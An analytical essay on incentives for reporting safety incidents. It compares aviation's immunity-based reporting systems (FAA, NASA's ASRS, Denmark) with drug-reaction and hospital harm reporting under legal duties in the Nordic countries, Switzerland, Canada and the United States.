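Aviation differs because its rules are mostly explicit. For example, a crew that descends through its assigned altitude often learns within seconds, from a cockpit alert or the controller, that it has broken a rule and roughly how. The only barrier left is at the last step of the chain, and it is the pilot's fear of the consequences. The FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate, and a signed account of the mistake would be useful evidence.

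No survey establishes how many pilots have stayed silent for fear of punishment. The best evidence is indirect: the FAA was willing to give up penalties to get reports. Pilots also miss some problems, such as a misheard instruction that nobody corrects or the effects of their own fatigue. Punishment is the main obstacle to reporting only for events that are hard to miss, though there are many of these.

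The difference greatly affects how much a remedy can achieve by making people more willing to report. In the invented example from the first section, 280 of 1,000 events reached the last step, so raising the share of people willing to report from 50% to 90% would increase reports from 140 to 252. If 95% of aviation events passed each of the first three steps, 857 of 1,000 would reach the last one. The same change in willingness would then increase reports from about 430 to about 770, a gain about three times as large.

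### A simple model of the decision

The last step is a choice, and a short inequality captures most of the reasons that people give. Someone who has recognised an event will report it when

C < B + p × L

Here C is the burden of reporting, which includes the effort, the blame and the risk of a lawsuit. B is whatever the reporter gains or cares about, such as a reply, a payment or the thought that the next patient will be safer. p is the chance that somebody discovers that an event went unreported, and L is the loss that follows if they do. Lethargy, missing forms, diffidence and legal worries raise C, while indifference and lack of feedback lower B.

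A doctor who has seen a drug reaction faces an expected penalty close to zero for not reporting it, because almost nobody checks whether a particular doctor has reported. The doctor therefore weighs a few minutes' effort against a small and distant benefit. This fits the surveys, in which respondents cite lack of time and missing forms more often than lawsuits.

A pilot's calculation has larger numbers in it. Take arbitrary units in which filling in the form costs 1, a suspension costs 20, and the satisfaction of having helped is worth 0.5. Suppose that the FAA has a 10% chance of finding out on its own. Reporting without any protection costs 21, while silence risks 0.1 × 20 = 2. The right-hand side is 2.5, so the pilot says nothing. There are several ways to change that:

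- If the FAA waives the suspension for pilots who report, C falls to 1. The right-hand side stays at 2.5, because a pilot who keeps quiet can still lose the certificate, so the pilot reports.
- If the FAA abolishes the suspension for everyone, C also falls to 1, but discovery now costs nothing and the right-hand side drops to 0.5. The pilot goes back to saying nothing.
- If the FAA keeps the suspension and punishes silence instead, L has to exceed 205, about ten times the suspension. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve the required loss to 102.5.

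The comparison between a conditional waiver and a general amnesty is the least obvious result. Immunity, a promise to waive some or all of the punishment for what people report, encourages reporting partly because they would otherwise be punished. A regulator that never punishes anyone has little to offer in exchange for a report, and has to rely on goodwill and forms that are easy to fill in.

The same inequality applies to firms, but effort matters less to a company with a compliance department, and lawsuits and publicity matter more. The chance of discovery depends on who else saw the event. A firm has to consider exposure if its customers were hurt, but it may not if its own employees were the only witnesses. Hospitals are often in the latter position, since TechTarget reports that they told patients about only around a third of the harm events in the inspector general's study.

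| Design feature | Effect in the model | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter or online forms | Lowers effort in C | Less detail in each report |
| Immunity for the person reporting | Lowers blame in C | Weak if silence carries no risk |
| Safe harbour (legal protection for an organisation that discloses under stated conditions) | Lowers legal risk in C | Firms may disclose only what the conditions cover |
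| Confidential reports | Lowers blame in C | Depends on trust in the recipient |
| Anonymous reports | Lowers blame in C further | Nobody can reply or ask questions, so B may fall |
| Feedback to reporters | Raises B | Takes staff time |
| Payment | Raises B | May attract trivial reports |
| Penalties for silence | Raises L | Weak when p is small |
| Inspections and protection for whistleblowers | Raises p | Costly, and may damage trust |
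| Training and clear definitions | None directly, but more events reach the decision | The effect may fade |

The model oversimplifies how people behave. It treats forgetting as a cost, but a nurse who intends to file a report at the end of her shift and forgets has not weighed costs against benefits. The size of B is also hard to predict. In one British study that Al Dweik's team reviewed, 32% of patients expected a reply to their report, yet only 1.9% said that a lack of detailed feedback might put them off reporting again. The lack of a reply may matter more to health workers, as the table of reasons suggests.

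### Events that never reach the decision

The inequality does not apply to an event that nobody recognised. A nurse who thinks an infection is part of the patient's illness does not weigh the reasons for and against reporting it, so immunity, payment and penalties do not change what she does.

The inspector general's figures give a rough limit on what better incentives alone could achieve. In the 2008 sample, hospitals captured 14% of harm events, and staff would normally have reported another 25%. Perfect incentives could therefore have raised the total to about 39%, but staff did not see the other 61% as reportable. In the 2018 sample, hospitals had certainly captured 35% and missed 49%. If better incentives had recovered every event that staff said they should have caught, and every missed event without a published reason, the share would have risen to about 42%. Getting staff to recognise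 harm and changing the rules that excluded it could have raised the share to about 65%, provided that staff then reported what they recognised.

That proviso is serious, since the administrators and nurses in Cullen's study expected few reports even of events they thought should be reported. Educational sessions have increased reporting of drug reactions, but García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the gains shrink over time.

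Incentives can also affect which events are recognised, especially in organisations. A hospital chooses its own definition of harm, and a narrow one means fewer forms, fewer investigations and less to explain to an inspector. A company chooses how closely to monitor its products, and if the law punishes it for hiding incidents it knows about but does not require it to look for others, the cheapest way to comply may be to keep fewer records.

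## Do immunity and anonymity raise reporting?

Immunity should raise reporting more among pilots than among hospital staff, because pilots usually know when something reportable has happened. American regulators have offered it, withdrawn it and offered it again since 1956, at first only for near-midair collisions, in which two aircraft pass dangerously close. Immunity does seem to raise reporting, but little of the evidence is quantitative. The biggest recorded jump in reports came when NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient, while the immunity stayed much the same.

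### Switching immunity on and off

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated air safety before the FAA existed, began collecting near-collision reports in February 1956. Pilots could report anonymously or give their names. The Board promised to keep names secret and not to use a report in a disciplinary case, but it could still punish a pilot based on other evidence. According to the FAA's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959), the Board ended the program after three years because new reports repeated what it already knew. The FAA replaced it with its own investigations, in which field staff could recommend enforcement.

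The FAA continued to invite voluntary reports without offering immunity, but by the end of 1967 it believed that fear of enforcement was stopping many people from reporting. Some of the reports it received lacked useful detail. In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the agency announced a one-year trial starting on 1 January 1968. It would take no action against anyone involved in a reported near-collision, even if a later investigation revealed a violation. A single report therefore protected both crews and the controller. The FAA also offered to withhold names from the public, but its own staff would see them because the form asked for a name, an address and a signature.

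The FAA then extended the trial twice. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) called reporting under the policy successful. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity to the end of 1971 so that the agency could check whether its new safety measures were working. The FAA then stopped offering immunity because, according to its official chronology, reprinted by Brown (2007) in *FAA History Lesson*, later reports had confirmed the findings from 1968.

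*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law journal article, is the standard account of what happened next. Eisenbraun writes that the number of reports "fell dramatically" once the FAA revoked the immunity, and that the agency abandoned the system because so few came in. This is the nearest thing to an on-off test of immunity, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Eisenbraun took the claim from congressional testimony in 1979, when aviation groups were fighting to keep a later immunity scheme. He also writes that the immunity ended after about a year, but it lasted four. Neither he nor the FAA's circulars give the number of reports before, during or after the programme, so there is no way to calculate the size of the fall.

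FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) cancelled the postage-free form on the same day as the immunity. It asked pilots to contact an FAA office by radio, by telephone or in person, listed their names among the details wanted, and did not offer to keep them from the public. Any fall in reports could therefore be due to the loss of the form and of confidentiality as well as the threat of punishment. The FAA did promise that its response to reports would be corrective and not disciplinary. If reports collapsed anyway, pilots seem to have given little weight to a general assurance from the agency that could suspend them.

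Counts of near-collisions also depend on how the FAA kept its records. After 1981, according to Moore (1987) in *Aviation Safety*, the agency cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that the skies were safe. A consumer group then obtained the raw field reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database. The FAA had been entering only reports that its inspectors had investigated, and some reports never got to headquarters. It later raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475, and for 1984 from 299 to 589. The original 1984 count had left out about half of the reports pilots sent in, so a "dramatic" fall in 1972 might also partly reflect how the FAA handled reports.

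Pilots did not stop reporting permanently. The FAA's *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* lists 568 reports for 1980 and 758 for 1985. In both years, though, a pilot could gain protection by sending NASA a separate report about the same event, so the figures do not show how pilots report when no protection is available.

### The same immunity with a different recipient

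In April 1975, four months after the crash of TWA Flight 514, the FAA announced a reporting programme covering every kind of safety incident. It granted immunity to people who reported promptly and to others involved in the same incident, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Despite these generous terms, few reports arrived.

The aviation community did not trust the FAA. According to Eisenbraun, people who had contributed to the earlier near-collision study believed that the agency had manipulated the data or left some out. The main airline pilots' union wanted a third party to process the reports and protect the reporters' names. Reynard, the long-serving director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people hesitate to describe their own errors to an authority that can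 discipline them, whatever it promises.

The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had researchers studying human error and no power over anyone's licence, to design and run a replacement. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 with an immunity close to the one the FAA had offered. Eisenbraun says reporting rose about tenfold. The abstract of *NASA aviation safety reporting system* gives 1,464 reports for the first quarter. Together, these figures suggest that the FAA's own programme had received very roughly 150 a quarter.

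This is better evidence than the 1972 episode, because immunity was available both before and after the recipient changed. It suggests that immunity does little to raise reporting if people don't trust whoever receives the report. It doesn't show that immunity is unnecessary, since NASA's system offered it too. The recipient was also not the only thing that changed. The FAA persuaded pilots' and controllers' organisations to recommend the new system to their members, and it agreed to keep the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. *NASA Reporting*, a document on an FAA safety website, credits much of the system's success to an advisory committee that involved those organisations in its design from the start.

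### What happens to a report

A pilot who has, say, descended below an assigned altitude fills in a form and sends it to NASA, not to the FAA. The form has a detachable strip with the pilot's name and contact details. Reynard describes the process as it worked in the mid-1990s:

1. A lawyer with an aviation background reads the report. Reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the name attached in both cases. NASA tells the sender that this has happened.
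2. The reader marks anything urgent for priority handling.
3. An analyst with experience as a pilot or controller studies the report and may telephone the sender with questions. Analysts may not contact anyone else to check the account.
4. The analyst cuts off the strip, stamps it with the date and posts it back. The sender also gets a thank-you letter, blank forms and the latest safety bulletin.
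5. The analyst deletes the names of people and companies and other identifying details, and adds notes on the causes and on what stopped the incident from becoming an accident. A second analyst checks the entry before it goes into the database.

In the early years, NASA aimed to remove names from reports within 72 hours and destroyed the original paper after 45 days. After that, NASA could not identify a reporter even if someone demanded it, and the only proof of who had reported was the strip the pilot kept.

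The pilot needs that strip to claim immunity, which comes in two kinds. *Use immunity* means the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against the sender. *Transactional immunity* means the FAA waives the penalty even if it learns of the violation another way, for example from radar or another pilot. The 1956 programme offered only use immunity. ASRS has always offered both, and use immunity has been written into federal regulations since 1979.

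The FAA waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not reveal that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must prove that he or she sent the report within ten days. If these conditions are met, the FAA may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence. A pilot with a recorded violation cannot use the waiver again for five years.

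Immunity raises reporting because pilots have only ten days to file. If they could wait until the FAA opened a case, they would report only when caught. The deadline often makes them decide before they know whether anyone noticed, so some will report events that the FAA would never have found.

### How much of the growth does immunity explain?

NASA expected about 2,000 reports a year but was soon receiving more than 5,000. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), annual reports grew from about 3,000 at the start to 32,000 by 1997. The starting figure looks low, since the 1,464 reports received in the first quarter are equivalent to about 5,900 a year, so the growth was probably closer to sixfold than elevenfold.

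Immunity cannot explain most of this growth, because the FAA narrowed it over the period. Until July 1979, one report protected everyone involved in the incident, as in 1968, and the sender had only five days to file or notify NASA. Since then the waiver has covered only the person who sends the report. Reports kept rising for nearly two decades after the change. More flights, wider knowledge of the system and growing trust in NASA could all have contributed.

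The growth since 1997 comes from reports that airlines forward to NASA. NASA estimated in 2025 that airlines forward all but about 18,900 of the reports it receives each year. Those 18,900 are fewer than the 1997 total, probably because many airline pilots now fill in their company's form instead of sending one directly to NASA.

Changes in who reported are more revealing than the total. Eisenbraun cites an analysis of roughly the first 14,000 reports, filed when the waiver covered everyone, which found that controllers sent 44.5% and pilots 47.5%. NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996) lists 2,568 reports for March 1996, including 2,452 from pilots and 83 from controllers. Monthly reports from controllers had fallen from roughly 180–200 to 83, while those from pilots had risen about twelvefold.

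One would expect this if immunity matters. Before 1979, a controller who reported a pilot's mistake also protected the pilot. Afterwards, pilots had to file their own reports to be protected. John Leyden, president of the controllers' union, predicted at the 1979 hearings that controllers would be very reluctant to report if they could implicate colleagues or pilots. But one month is a small sample, and 1996 was 17 years after the change. According to Moore, three-quarters of the controllers lost their jobs after the 1981 strike, so most of those reporting in 1996 had not been reporting in the 1970s.

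The 1979 rule may also have inflated the total. If a captain and a first officer each need a strip to be protected, one event produces two reports. Eisenbraun expected this at the time and thought it might keep the number of reports up while changing their character.

| Period | Recipient | Protection from punishment | What happened to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1959 | Civil Aeronautics Board | Report not used as evidence; anonymous reports allowed | No counts; reports became repetitive |
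| 1959–1967 | FAA | None | FAA believed that many incidents went unreported |
| 1968–1971 | FAA | Everyone involved in a reported near-collision | FAA called it successful; no counts |
| 1972–1975 | FAA | None | Said to have fallen dramatically; no counts |
| 1975–1976 | FAA | Everyone involved, with exceptions | Few reports |
| 1976–1979 | NASA | Much the same as in 1975–1976 | About ten times as many, over 5,000 a year |
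| Since July 1979 | NASA | Only the person reporting, with conditions | 32,000 a year by 1997; controllers' share fell sharply |

The changes of 1972, 1976 and 1979 allow before-and-after comparisons, but other things changed as well, and the rise to 32,000 is only a trend. None of these rows is a controlled comparison, in which the FAA would have protected some pilots and not others over the same months and counted the reports from each group.

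The table also lacks the most disputed case. In March 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond proposed abolishing the penalty waiver but keeping NASA's role, the confidentiality of names, and the ban on using reports as evidence (use immunity). Aviation groups said this would ruin the system. After congressional hearings, Bond settled for the narrower waiver, so his original proposal was never tested. Reynard, who had no power to grant waivers and called NASA an observer in the dispute, thought a successful system could conceivably start without the waiver but not without use immunity.

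### Denmark's law of 2001

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers had reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, because the authorities could punish them and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom-of-information rules. That year, the Danish parliament passed a law that obliges controllers to report incidents, protects them from punishment if they do so in time, and forbids the office that receives the reports from revealing who sent them. As in the United States, the protection does not cover accidents or sabotage.

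Danish air traffic control recorded many times more reports in the first year after the law changed than in the year before. The new law is almost certainly the main cause, because air traffic does not multiply in a year and controllers do not suddenly become careless.

It is much harder to say which part of the law caused the increase. Parliament introduced a duty to report, immunity and a guarantee of secrecy at once, and every controller learned from the launch that the authorities wanted reports. Many of the additional reports may also have concerned minor events that controllers had not previously considered reportable. Researchers could separate these from the serious incidents that people had been hiding by comparing reports of a fixed kind of event, such as two aircraft coming closer than the minimum distance, before and after the law. Radar recordings could supply an independent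 count of such events.

Combining immunity with a duty to report makes reporting less risky and staying silent riskier. The 1968 immunity in the United States worked similarly but more weakly, since anyone involved in a near-collision could still face enforcement if nobody reported it.

### Anonymous and confidential reports

Reports to NASA are confidential when they arrive and become anonymous a few days later, once the analyst has returned the identification strip, so NASA has only a short time to ask questions. People in the 1979 dispute often said simply that NASA offered anonymity.

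Eisenbraun reports that analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those. So roughly 11% of reports gained something from a conversation, or about 600 a year when NASA was receiving 5,500. If every report had arrived without a name, analysts could not have called to fill the gaps they saw in those 600. The other 89% would have lost little at this step.

People who report anonymously also can't get a personal reply. NASA sends each reporter the strip, a letter and a bulletin, which arrive within days. Reynard considered feedback essential, because people who see no result stop reporting. A hospital that receives unsigned forms can publish a newsletter about what it has changed, but it can't tell a nurse that her report led to a new label on a drug.

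Anonymity also makes immunity harder to offer. Someone who reported anonymously cannot easily prove it to a regulator, so the regulator has no one to grant a waiver to. The 1956 programme accepted anonymous reports and offered no waiver. NASA's strip gets around this problem by leaving the only proof with the reporter.

Unsigned reports are also hard to count and check. If two nurses separately report the same overdose, an analyst who can't contact either of them may record two events. If someone with a grudge against a surgeon files a report, nobody can question them about it. NASA doesn't verify most reports either, but people who sign their reports and may get a phone call have a reason to be careful.

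The argument for anonymity is that some people will not report without it. When NASA surveyed pilots and promised them anonymity, their answers reportedly implied at least twice as many near-midair collisions, bird strikes and runway incursions as official records showed. AviationPros' *Pilots poll offers unsettling views on safety* attributes this figure to an unnamed person familiar with the results. Even if the figure is right, anonymity may not explain the whole gap, because interviewers also asked pilots directly and two crews may have described the same near-collision.

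Hospitals have used anonymous forms too. Australian anaesthetists set up a national scheme in the late 1980s, and intensive care units in Australia and the United States later adopted similar ones. These schemes show that clinicians will describe mistakes on an unsigned form, but not how many more they describe than they would on a signed one. A hospital group could measure the difference by giving signed forms to some wards and unsigned forms to similar ones, and using chart review to check how much harm occurred on each.

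Anonymity probably matters less in hospitals than these schemes' designers assume. In the inspector general's studies of Medicare patients, staff had not recognised most of the unreported harm as something to report, and anonymity does not change that. It helps with events that staff recognise but are ashamed of, such as a wrong dose that only one nurse knows about.

### Taking the aviation model to the Veterans Affairs hospitals

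The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest hospital network in the United States, made the most direct attempt to copy ASRS. In 2000 it agreed with NASA to set up the Patient Safety Reporting System. Hospital staff could send reports to NASA, whose analysts removed names and identifying details, as they did for pilots. The VA already had an internal system in which hospitals investigated events themselves, and the NASA system gave staff who did not want to report internally another way to report.

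NASA could bring the VA its reputation, its analysts and its methods for protecting names. But it could not reproduce the protection of the FAA's penalty waiver, because a supervisor can discipline a doctor who makes a mistake, a state board can restrict the doctor's licence, and a patient can sue. Even if the VA had copied the waiver exactly, it would have bound only the VA.

Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report to NASA, since the strip that proves they filed may help them keep their licence. A nurse who reports a near miss to NASA gains much less. Confidentiality makes reporting safer for both, but the nurse often risks little by saying nothing.

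Having two routes makes the number of reports hard to interpret. Staff who trusted the VA's internal system would seldom need NASA's, so a small number of reports to NASA could be a good sign. It could equally mean that staff had never heard of NASA's system or were too busy to fill in a second form. The VA experience therefore cannot show whether confidentiality raises reporting in hospitals unless someone counts the reports from both routes and compares the total with the harm that chart reviewers find.

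### Who else does the protection shelter?

In 1979 Bond objected that immunity let rule-breakers escape. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and that the immunity had prevented another 116, about a quarter of the total. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. This could be seen as abuse, or as what a reporting system is supposed to achieve, since the airline was encouraging pilots to write down every marginal event.

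Congressman John Burton, who chaired the hearings, disputed the numbers. He found that in about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed. In another 40%, the FAA's own inspectors had noted faults in the agency's equipment or procedures. If these shares apply to Bond's 116 cases, about 37 cases in two years had neither problem. ASRS managers also checked roughly 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for 175 of them, or 5%. In 21 of those, the waiver did not apply and the FAA could have gone ahead.

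Bond's critics could weigh these losses against the hazards that the reports revealed. One night a pilot approaching Las Vegas flew at 3,500 feet under a controller's direction and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. He landed safely and wrote to NASA. His was the second report of the problem, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. The FAA evidently had not known about this hazard, although Bond claimed that it already knew about most of what ASRS found. Nobody has measured how often each side was right, and Reynard admits that it is impossible to document accidents that did not happen.

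The objection is more serious when it concerns companies. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline normally avoids a fine if it reports a violation before the agency finds it, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used the program to disclose that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on some of its Boeing 737s. An FAA supervisor then let it keep carrying passengers on uninspected aircraft for several days. Some of the aircraft had cracks. The public learned of this in 2008, after FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress, and the agency proposed a fine.

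Southwest's disclosure protected the company while it continued the violation it had disclosed. Defenders of such programmes can reply that the rules protect an airline only if it stops the violation. The FAA failed to enforce that condition, and the supervisor was too close to the airline. The programme also created a record of the violation, which later helped to expose what had happened. Without the programme, Southwest might have carried out the missed inspections and told no one.

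That reply is right about the rules, but pilots and airlines still differ in how much a regulator can learn without their reports. A pilot's report contains information that exists only in the pilot's memory, such as a misread chart or a moment of confusion, and the FAA can get it only by asking. The missed inspections were visible in Southwest's maintenance records, which FAA inspectors had the power to examine. When a regulator waives a penalty in exchange for a company's report, it may be getting information it could have found by inspecting the company's records. Anyone designing a safe harbour for AI developers faces the same problem.

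Use immunity limits the damage to deterrence because the regulator can still punish on evidence from other sources. This deters only if inspectors or whistleblowers can supply that evidence, as two FAA employees did in the Southwest case. NASA's system has a further safeguard, since the office that receives the reports does not regulate the airline and gains nothing by going easy on it. At Southwest, the FAA office that received the disclosure was also responsible for supervising the airline.

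## Do legal duties and penalties raise reporting?

Immunity makes it safer to report. A legal duty instead adds a loss for silence (L) to the model of the reporter's decision, weighted by the chance that somebody discovers the omission (p). Duties on doctors have brought no measurable gain in reporting, and those on hospitals seem to have brought a modest one. Companies that make drugs or run driverless cars also have a legal duty to report, and they file many reports, but nobody knows how much they leave out.

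### Doctors

Reporting drug reactions is voluntary for health workers in Finland, while the other Nordic countries impose duties to report. Those duties have not brought high reporting rates. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* (Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues, 2022) cites studies from the neighbouring countries over 30 years in which underreporting ranged from 75% to 99%, close to the range in Hazell and Shakir's international review. Nobody seems to have measured the Finnish rate by the same methods, so underreporting could still be worse there.

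The comparison also assumes that health workers know the law. Of the 132 Finnish doctors, nurses and pharmacists in Sandberg's survey, 40% wrongly believed that the law obliged them to report, and only 17% knew that it did not. If Finnish health workers often think they have a duty, comparing Finland with its neighbours reveals little about how a duty affects reporting.

Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious or previously unknown reactions. *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler, 2026) cites an eight-year study in which 5% of hospital admissions caused by drug reactions were reported, as were 12% of the deaths that followed in hospital. The 5% is about the same as the rate Hazell and Shakir found in the typical study, regardless of the law.

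Strobel's team surveyed 1,108 Swiss doctors and pharmacists. About 65% knew about the duty to report, but only 42% of those who answered the question had learned in training which reactions to report. In the Swiss survey, 51% had ever reported a reaction, compared with 58% in the Finnish one. The Finnish respondents were mostly pharmacists and the Swiss mostly doctors, so the seven-point gap means little. Both surveys probably underrepresent people who never report, and the Swiss respondents were only about 2% of the country's doctors and pharmacists.

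Punishment for not reporting seems to be very rare. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, name France, Australia and the United States as countries with rules on reporting, and write that to their knowledge no country has enforced such a duty. They mention this in passing and did not search for cases, but no published count of punished doctors seems to exist.

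Enforcement would be hard in any case. A regulator would have to prove that a doctor suspected the drug, and a doctor who never wrote the suspicion down leaves no evidence of it. The duty may even make reporting seem riskier, because 24% of the Swiss respondents mentioned legal concerns about what might follow from a report as an obstacle.

### Canada puts the duty on hospitals

Health Canada, the national regulator, had collected voluntary reports since 1965, but reporting stayed low despite simpler ways to report, teaching modules and awareness campaigns. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019) describes the government's decision to make hospital reporting mandatory. Since 16 December 2019, hospitals have had to report a serious drug reaction within 30 days of first documenting it. The rules also cover medical device failures. Hospitals need not report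 a reaction if they lack basic facts such as the drug's name or the patient's age and sex.

The duty falls on an organisation with records, managers and a budget, so reporting does not depend on one busy doctor remembering to do it. But the 30-day deadline never starts for a reaction that nobody documents.

Hospitals' share of all the reports Health Canada received rose from 1.3% to 9%, according to Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program*, as quoted by the news site Western Standard. Unless the national total fell sharply, hospitals must have sent several times as many reports as before. Some of the rise may be relabelling, since a pharmacist who once reported in her own name may now report on the hospital's behalf. Even so, this is the clearest sign in medicine that a duty on institutions raises reporting.

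Reporting by Canadian hospitals remains very low. Health Canada (2022) counted 11,216 hospital reports up to the end of April 2022, an average of 386 a month. That count includes device reports, and Health Canada's *Serious adverse drug reactions and medical device incidents reported by Canadian hospitals* (2023) attributes spikes in April and May 2020 to protective equipment. Lau, Cragg and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing and Comparing Adverse Drug Events Documented in 2 Spontaneous Reporting Systems*, put hospital admissions from adverse drug events in Canada at over 700,000 a year. That category is wider than the one hospitals must report by law, but even if only a quarter of those admissions counted as serious reactions, hospitals would be reporting fewer than 3% of them.

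The government expected the rules to cost $523 million over ten years, with hospitals bearing nearly all of it. At 386 reports a month, that is more than $11,000 per report, so officials must have expected either far more reports or very large fixed costs.

Lavallée's team studied the law's effect at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec. They read 500 randomly chosen patient records from 2018 to 2021 and found 302 serious adverse events. They found no sign that anyone had reported any of these events to Health Canada, before or after the law took effect. However, the hospital's own registry held 76 reports from about 32,000 stays after that date.

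The two findings are compatible, and the sample was too small to show whether the law worked. The 250 patients from 2020 and 2021 had 162 serious events. At that rate, the 32,000 stays would have produced about 20,700 events, and the 76 reports would cover roughly 0.4% of them. A sample of 162 events would contain less than one reported event on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The team gives no registry count from before the law, so 76 could be a large increase from almost none. They also counted any undesirable medical event in a medicated patient unless another cause was proven, which is a broad definition for people with heart disease. Even if nine in ten of the events had nothing to do with a drug, the hospital would have reported less than 4% of the rest.

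Which reports arrive depends heavily on who finds it convenient to send them. Lau's team studied two reporting tools that Vancouver-area hospitals could use to comply with the law. On the stand-alone form, 154 of 375 events involved a single contrast dye for medical scans, and imaging staff sent nearly half the reports. The other tool, which was built into routine care, collected four to six times as many comparable reactions.

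In November 2023, a member of parliament asked whether Health Canada had published each hospital's reports so that patients could see which hospitals were breaking the law, and what the department's position was on hospitals that report too little or not at all (openparliament.ca, 2023). The reports alone would not show which hospitals were breaking the law, because a hospital with few reports may have had few reactions, and checking that requires reading patient files.

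### What American hospitals pass on

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) read patient files. Its 2025 memorandum, a companion to the main study of harm to Medicare patients, followed 94 events that hospitals had already captured in their own systems. Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these events, and HHS OIG found that they had reported five. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true reporting rate anywhere from about one in eight to three in five, allowing only for chance.

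Hospitals complied more often with Medicare's reporting requirement than with the states'. Nine of the events were infections that Medicare required hospitals to enter in a national tracking system, and they entered four. State law required hospitals to report eight of the events, and they reported one, in which a patient's blood-clot medicine caused bleeding and permanent brain injury. Two events fell under both requirements. The seven events that hospitals did not report to states included two deaths, one of them a patient who had waited five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue.

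Confusion about definitions explains at least some of the missing reports. One hospital did not report a *C. difficile* infection, a bowel infection that spreads easily in hospitals, because staff thought the patient had brought it in. The inspector general's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The mistake may have been honest, but reporting fewer infections also makes a hospital look better. Medicare can cut a hospital's payments by 1% if it does not routinely report certain infections, but the same programme cuts payments to the hospitals with the worst scores. Sending in no data will attract attention, but classifying a doubtful case in the hospital's favour probably won't.

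In *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012), the HHS inspector general had already tested the state systems on patients discharged in October 2008. The study started from every harm event the inspector general's physicians had found, including those the hospitals had missed.

| | October 2008 sample | October 2018 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Events examined | 293, captured or not | 94, all captured |
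| Requirements covered | States | States and Medicare |
| Events that hospitals had to report | 35 | 15 |
| Reported as required | 3 | 5 |
| Captured internally but not reported | 1 | 10 |

In the earlier sample, hospitals had no internal record of 31 of the 32 events that they failed to report. The inspector general concluded that hospitals more often failed to identify events than neglected to report known ones. In the later figures, hospitals captured more harm but reported only a third of the captured events that they had to report. The table cannot show what share of all reportable harm reached the authorities in 2018, because the memorandum left out events that hospitals had missed.

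Pennsylvania required hospitals to report every harm event, however slight. In the 2008 sample, hospitals there reported three of 22 events, while those in the other states reported none of 13. The difference could be chance. Under Pennsylvania's rule, staff need not decide whether an event is serious enough to report. The state received a report of every event that a Pennsylvania hospital had recorded internally. Hospitals there never recorded the other 19, so the broad legal definition did not help staff recognise them.

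State enforcement may also discourage reporting. In 2008, 23 of the 26 systems in operation (25 states and the District of Columbia) routinely investigated the events that hospitals reported. Hospitals in those systems could therefore avoid an investigation by not reporting an event, unless somebody else complained. Officials from 15 of the 26 systems told the inspector general that hospitals don't always report events, according to Fierce Healthcare.

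One comparison suggests that legal duties may raise reporting. The same hospitals reported 33% of the captured events they were required to report, but only 9% (seven of 79) of those they were not. However, the two groups of events differ in kind and severity, and the 9% leaves out confidential reports to patient safety organisations, which the law shields even from the inspector general.

### Drug makers and the 15-day rule

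Pharmaceutical companies have a more precise duty. A company selling a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first learning of it. Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015) defines serious reactions as including death, life-threatening illness, admission to hospital, disability and birth defects, and unexpected reactions as those not listed on the drug's current label. The company does not have to decide whether the drug caused the reaction, or even whether the account is accurate.

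Most reports reach regulators through companies. In the United States, about 85% go to the manufacturer first, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015), an article from Stanford's business school. A researcher quoted in the article says that only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports in 2013 went straight to the FDA, which would put the companies' share nearer 95%, though the two figures may count different kinds of report. In Canada, reporters with a legal duty submitted 93.6% of reports in one year, according to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*.

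Such shares make the duty look more effective than it is. Companies mostly forward what doctors and patients have chosen to tell them, so the rule ensures that those reports are passed on but doesn't make doctors or patients more likely to report. If a doctor tells no one about a reaction, the company's 15-day deadline never starts.

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, examined more than 1.6 million reports that manufacturers sent under the rule between January 2004 and June 2014. Companies missed the deadline for 9.9% of them. According to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported*, 5.2% arrived after 16 to 90 days, 2.2% after 91 to 180 days, and 2.5%, or about 40,000 reports, after more than 180 days.

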